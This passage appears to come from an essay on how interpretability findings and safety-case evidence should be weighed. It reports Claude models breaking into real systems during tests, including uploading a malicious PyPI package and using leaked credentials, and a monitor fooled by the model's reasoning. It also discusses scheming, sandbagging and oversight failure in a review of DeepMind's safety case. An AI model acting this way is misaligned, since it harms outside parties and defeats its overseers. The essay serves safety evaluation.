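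Real incidents provide another check. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet access. Anthropic later said that its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had found three such incidents but overlooked a group of transcripts containing a fourth. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found all four and no others as serious. Finding four out of four gives a lower bound of 47 percent on the scan's detection rate, at 95 percent confidence, and Anthropic already knew about those four when it ran the scan. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, asks whether Anthropic can be sure it would notice dangerous behaviour, given that it found the first three incidents only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

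### Explanations that reassure

At first, Anthropic explained the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. It said the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. The models had often stated this belief in their reasoning. This explanation is reassuring only if the models would have stopped had they known the targets were real, a point Karvonen and colleagues made about such claims in general.

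In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then entered a security company's database using credentials leaked by one of those systems.

Anthropic tested the explanation by editing the transcript just before the model committed to the upload and running the model again from there. When the researchers added evidence that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. But the model went ahead about 45 percent of the time with or without that evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22 percent of runs.

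The original explanation was therefore partly right, since certainty stopped the attack, but it was wrong on the most important point, because strong evidence of possible harm to real people made little difference. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness, and writes that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based on its statements.

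The edited transcripts did not perfectly reproduce the original situation, and the model may have been continuing harmful behaviour from earlier in the session. Anthropic is generally less sure how to interpret such experiments than how to interpret a model's written reasoning, but it has the most confidence in comparisons between conditions, such as this one.

Experiments gave more support to a similar explanation of another model's behaviour. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. Without the experiments, the two explanations would have seemed about equally plausible.

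The model's internals contributed little to this result. Claude Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated at 234 of its actions, and at 44 of those the NLA explanations indicated that the environment was real. A reader can't interpret that number without knowing how often NLA explanations describe simulated systems as real. When the model answered later questions, some explanations described it as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic points out that this may only describe the text, because the model was writing an argument for continuing. Anthropic treats the interpretability results as inconclusive on their own.

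Researchers could test the NLA description of Claude Mythos Preview's "legitimate" workaround in the same way. They could edit the session so that the user explicitly forbids the workaround, then see whether the model still tries it.

Reassuring explanations are especially risky when people use them to dismiss an alarm. Suppose an alarm raises the probability of a flaw to 24 percent, and an investigator then finds an innocent explanation. If investigators can find one for 90 percent of false alarms and 60 percent of real flaws, the probability falls only to 17 percent. To bring it back to 5 percent, innocent explanations would have to be six times as common for false alarms as for real flaws. Reassuring explanations can also mislead automated monitors. Anthropic found that a new monitor would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment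 was simulated.

### Activities that reassure without informing

Safety engineers have long worried about work that increases confidence without revealing anything about the system. Drew Rae and Rob Alexander call this "probative blindness". A search whose detection rate equals its false-alarm rate is an exact example. It leaves the probability of a flaw at 5 percent in the calculation above, but people who know only that experts spent weeks on it may feel much safer.

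*Clear, Compelling Arguments* warns about "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already believe. It objects to calling an AI system safe on the grounds that its developer could not find problems at release. It argues that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not just because they don't crash in tests. For interpretability, this favours using alarms during training to find and fix faulty training environments over citing a clean search at the end as evidence of safety.

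One remedy is to assign someone to attack the case. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson recommends that reviewers try to show that a system is unsafe, to counter the confirmation bias of those who built the case. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* also recommends outside "safety-case red-teamers", who look for defeaters.

Someone also has to keep track of the defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each one, based on a review of 46 papers. The record covers how people found the doubt, why they take it seriously, where it applies, how they responded and what risk remains. It also includes whether the search was systematic or opportunistic. The card for the concealment feature would list the finding as opportunistic and from an early version of the model. If someone later dismissed the doubt, the card would keep their reasons,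 so others could reopen it if those reasons proved wrong. The paper demonstrates the cards in two case studies but doesn't test whether using them leads to better decisions.

Weak evidence for one claim can limit confidence in a whole argument. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* examines a fragment of a safety case that holds only if all seven of its components hold. To be 95 percent confident in the fragment, a reader must be about 99.3 percent confident in each component, because 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. If one component is a clean search that deserves only 90 percent confidence, the fragment can't deserve more than 90 percent. A developer can raise that limit by supporting the same claim in several ways that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

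### The review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

A published safety case from Google DeepMind shows what outside critics can find. It argues that Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The safety case says a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation, and it uses tests to argue that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities.

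Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months reviewing Google DeepMind's scheming inability safety case (*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, 2026). They praised the clarity of the argument and Google DeepMind's decision to publish it, but found serious gaps.

First, they looked for counterexamples to the claim that severe harm requires great stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012, bad code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes, which led to losses of more than $460 million. In both cases, the code reached a trusted system and ordinary checks failed, though nobody had hidden anything. A misaligned model with similar access might not need much stealth either. Even a perfect search for concealment inside the model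 would not answer this objection, because the weakness is in the claim that severe harm requires great stealth.

They then found that the test results moderately supported the claim that Gemini does not reliably show top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks such stealth in real use. The results on situational awareness had the same pattern. The same criticism applies to clean searches of a model's internals, because finding nothing in the transcripts studied is much better evidence about those transcripts than about the model in general.

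Barrett and colleagues also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments against relying on a safety case. They argued that:

- the tests could not establish that the abilities were absent, partly because the model might have underperformed on purpose;
- the case relied too much on human oversight, which can fail through time pressure, alert fatigue and excessive trust in automation;
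- tests of a product cannot justify deployment without evidence about the organisation and the process that produced it.

The conclusion of the first counter-case, based on experience in other industries, is that behavioural tests of a black-box model cannot alone provide enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment. This is a good reason to look inside models. But a clean white-box search doesn't automatically provide the missing assurance, because it is also a test that the model has passed, and we still have to ask what it would miss.

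The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, although it was unclear whether Google DeepMind had used it to make one or had intended it only as research. They also had little contact with the company, so some of the information they found missing may exist.

They chose not to give numerical estimates of the strength of the evidence in their main text because the necessary probabilities were too subjective and many of the tests overlapped. Two reviewers who tried this kind of analysis found the process valuable but the outputs not directly useful. The same caution applies to the 5 and 60 percent used above. Such calculations are good for working out which unknown quantity matters most, but a safety case shouldn't present the resulting figure as a measurement.

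Barrett and colleagues advise reviewers to form their own view of the risks and evidence before reading the developer's. Interpretability reviewers could do this by reading a transcript and the tool's output before they see what the developer thinks the output means.

### What each kind of finding may do

In the table below, a finding's standing depends on how researchers obtained it and what they want to use it for. An "unlogged observation" is something a researcher noticed without recording the search. A "logged lead" comes with a record of what the researchers examined and how they chose what to report.

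| Finding | What it may do in a safety case | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Unlogged observation | Prompt an investigation, and enter the case as a defeater that needs an answer | Support a claim that the model is safe, or dismiss an alarm |
| Logged lead | Justify extra monitoring or a delay if the possible harm is serious | Reassure, or establish what the model knew or intended |
| Lead with an intervention | Help to choose a remedy, and support a causal claim about the cases tested | Establish that the feature's label is right, or that the effect holds in other versions |
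| Confirmed finding | Support the exact claim tested, with its error rates, for that version and kind of task | Support a broader claim, or carry over to a retrained model without a new test |
| Clean search with measured detection | Lower the probability of the kinds of flaw on which researchers measured detection | Rule out other kinds of flaw, or justify a release on its own |

The concealment feature is an unlogged observation unless Anthropic has a record of how its researchers found it. Anthropic's steering experiments on destructive actions count as leads with an intervention. They could help Anthropic decide what to change in training, but it would then have to check the change on the new model.

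A clean search with an unknown detection rate has no row of its own. A developer can report where it looked, which helps others decide where to look next, but the safety case should be just as strong without that report. The risk update's case would be just as strong without its remark about its limited white-box work.

An explanation's place in the table depends on how researchers checked it. The explanation "The model thought it was in a simulation" was at best a logged lead until Anthropic tested it by editing the transcripts. Changing the prompt counts as a check, just as changing activations does, and the results are often easier to interpret. If an explanation leads researchers to faulty training data, as happened with the Russian answers, it no longer has to rely on the tool that produced it.

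### Objections from both sides

Someone who would accept only confirmed findings could object that developers won't apply these rules evenly. Developers decide which observations to log and which searches to measure. Under pressure to release a model, they could call an inconvenient alarm a mere observation and answer it with a plausible story. Anthropic withdrew its explanation of the cybersecurity incidents after further work, but another company might not do that work. Giving no weight to unconfirmed findings would remove this discretion.

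This objection is largely right about reassuring findings, which the table already treats strictly. For alarms, the proposed rule would make matters worse, because a developer could ignore every warning until someone confirmed it, and could decide not to run the confirming test. It would be better to let alarms count before they are confirmed and have an outsider check the log and the answers to each defeater. The outsider also needs to be free to report what it finds. METR saw the unredacted version of Anthropic's February report, but Anthropic had the right to veto publication of METR's review.

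The permissive side's best objection is that, mathematically, if an alarm would raise the probability of a flaw, the absence of an alarm must lower it. In the first example, the probability of a flaw rises to 24 percent for the 12.5 percent of models that get an alarm and falls to 2.3 percent for the rest. The weighted average must equal the starting probability of 5 percent, and it does. It would therefore be inconsistent to count alarms as evidence but not clean searches.

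This objection also has a practical version, which is that developers have to make decisions now and may rely on worse evidence if they ignore clean searches. METR complained that Anthropic's main evidence for a limit on Claude Opus 4.6's ability to work autonomously was a survey of 16 employees. It would be odd to accept the survey and reject several weeks of work by interpretability researchers.

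Holding the survey to the same standard, as METR did, answers the practical version. The mathematical point is correct, but an alarm and a clean search can change the probability of a flaw by very different amounts. Suppose a search detects only 10 percent of flawed models and raises a false alarm for 0.5 percent of sound ones. An alarm then raises the probability of a flaw from 5 to 51 percent, while a clean search lowers it to 4.5 percent. A developer who ignores the clean search is off by half a percentage point, a much smaller error than assuming that the search would have found the flaw.
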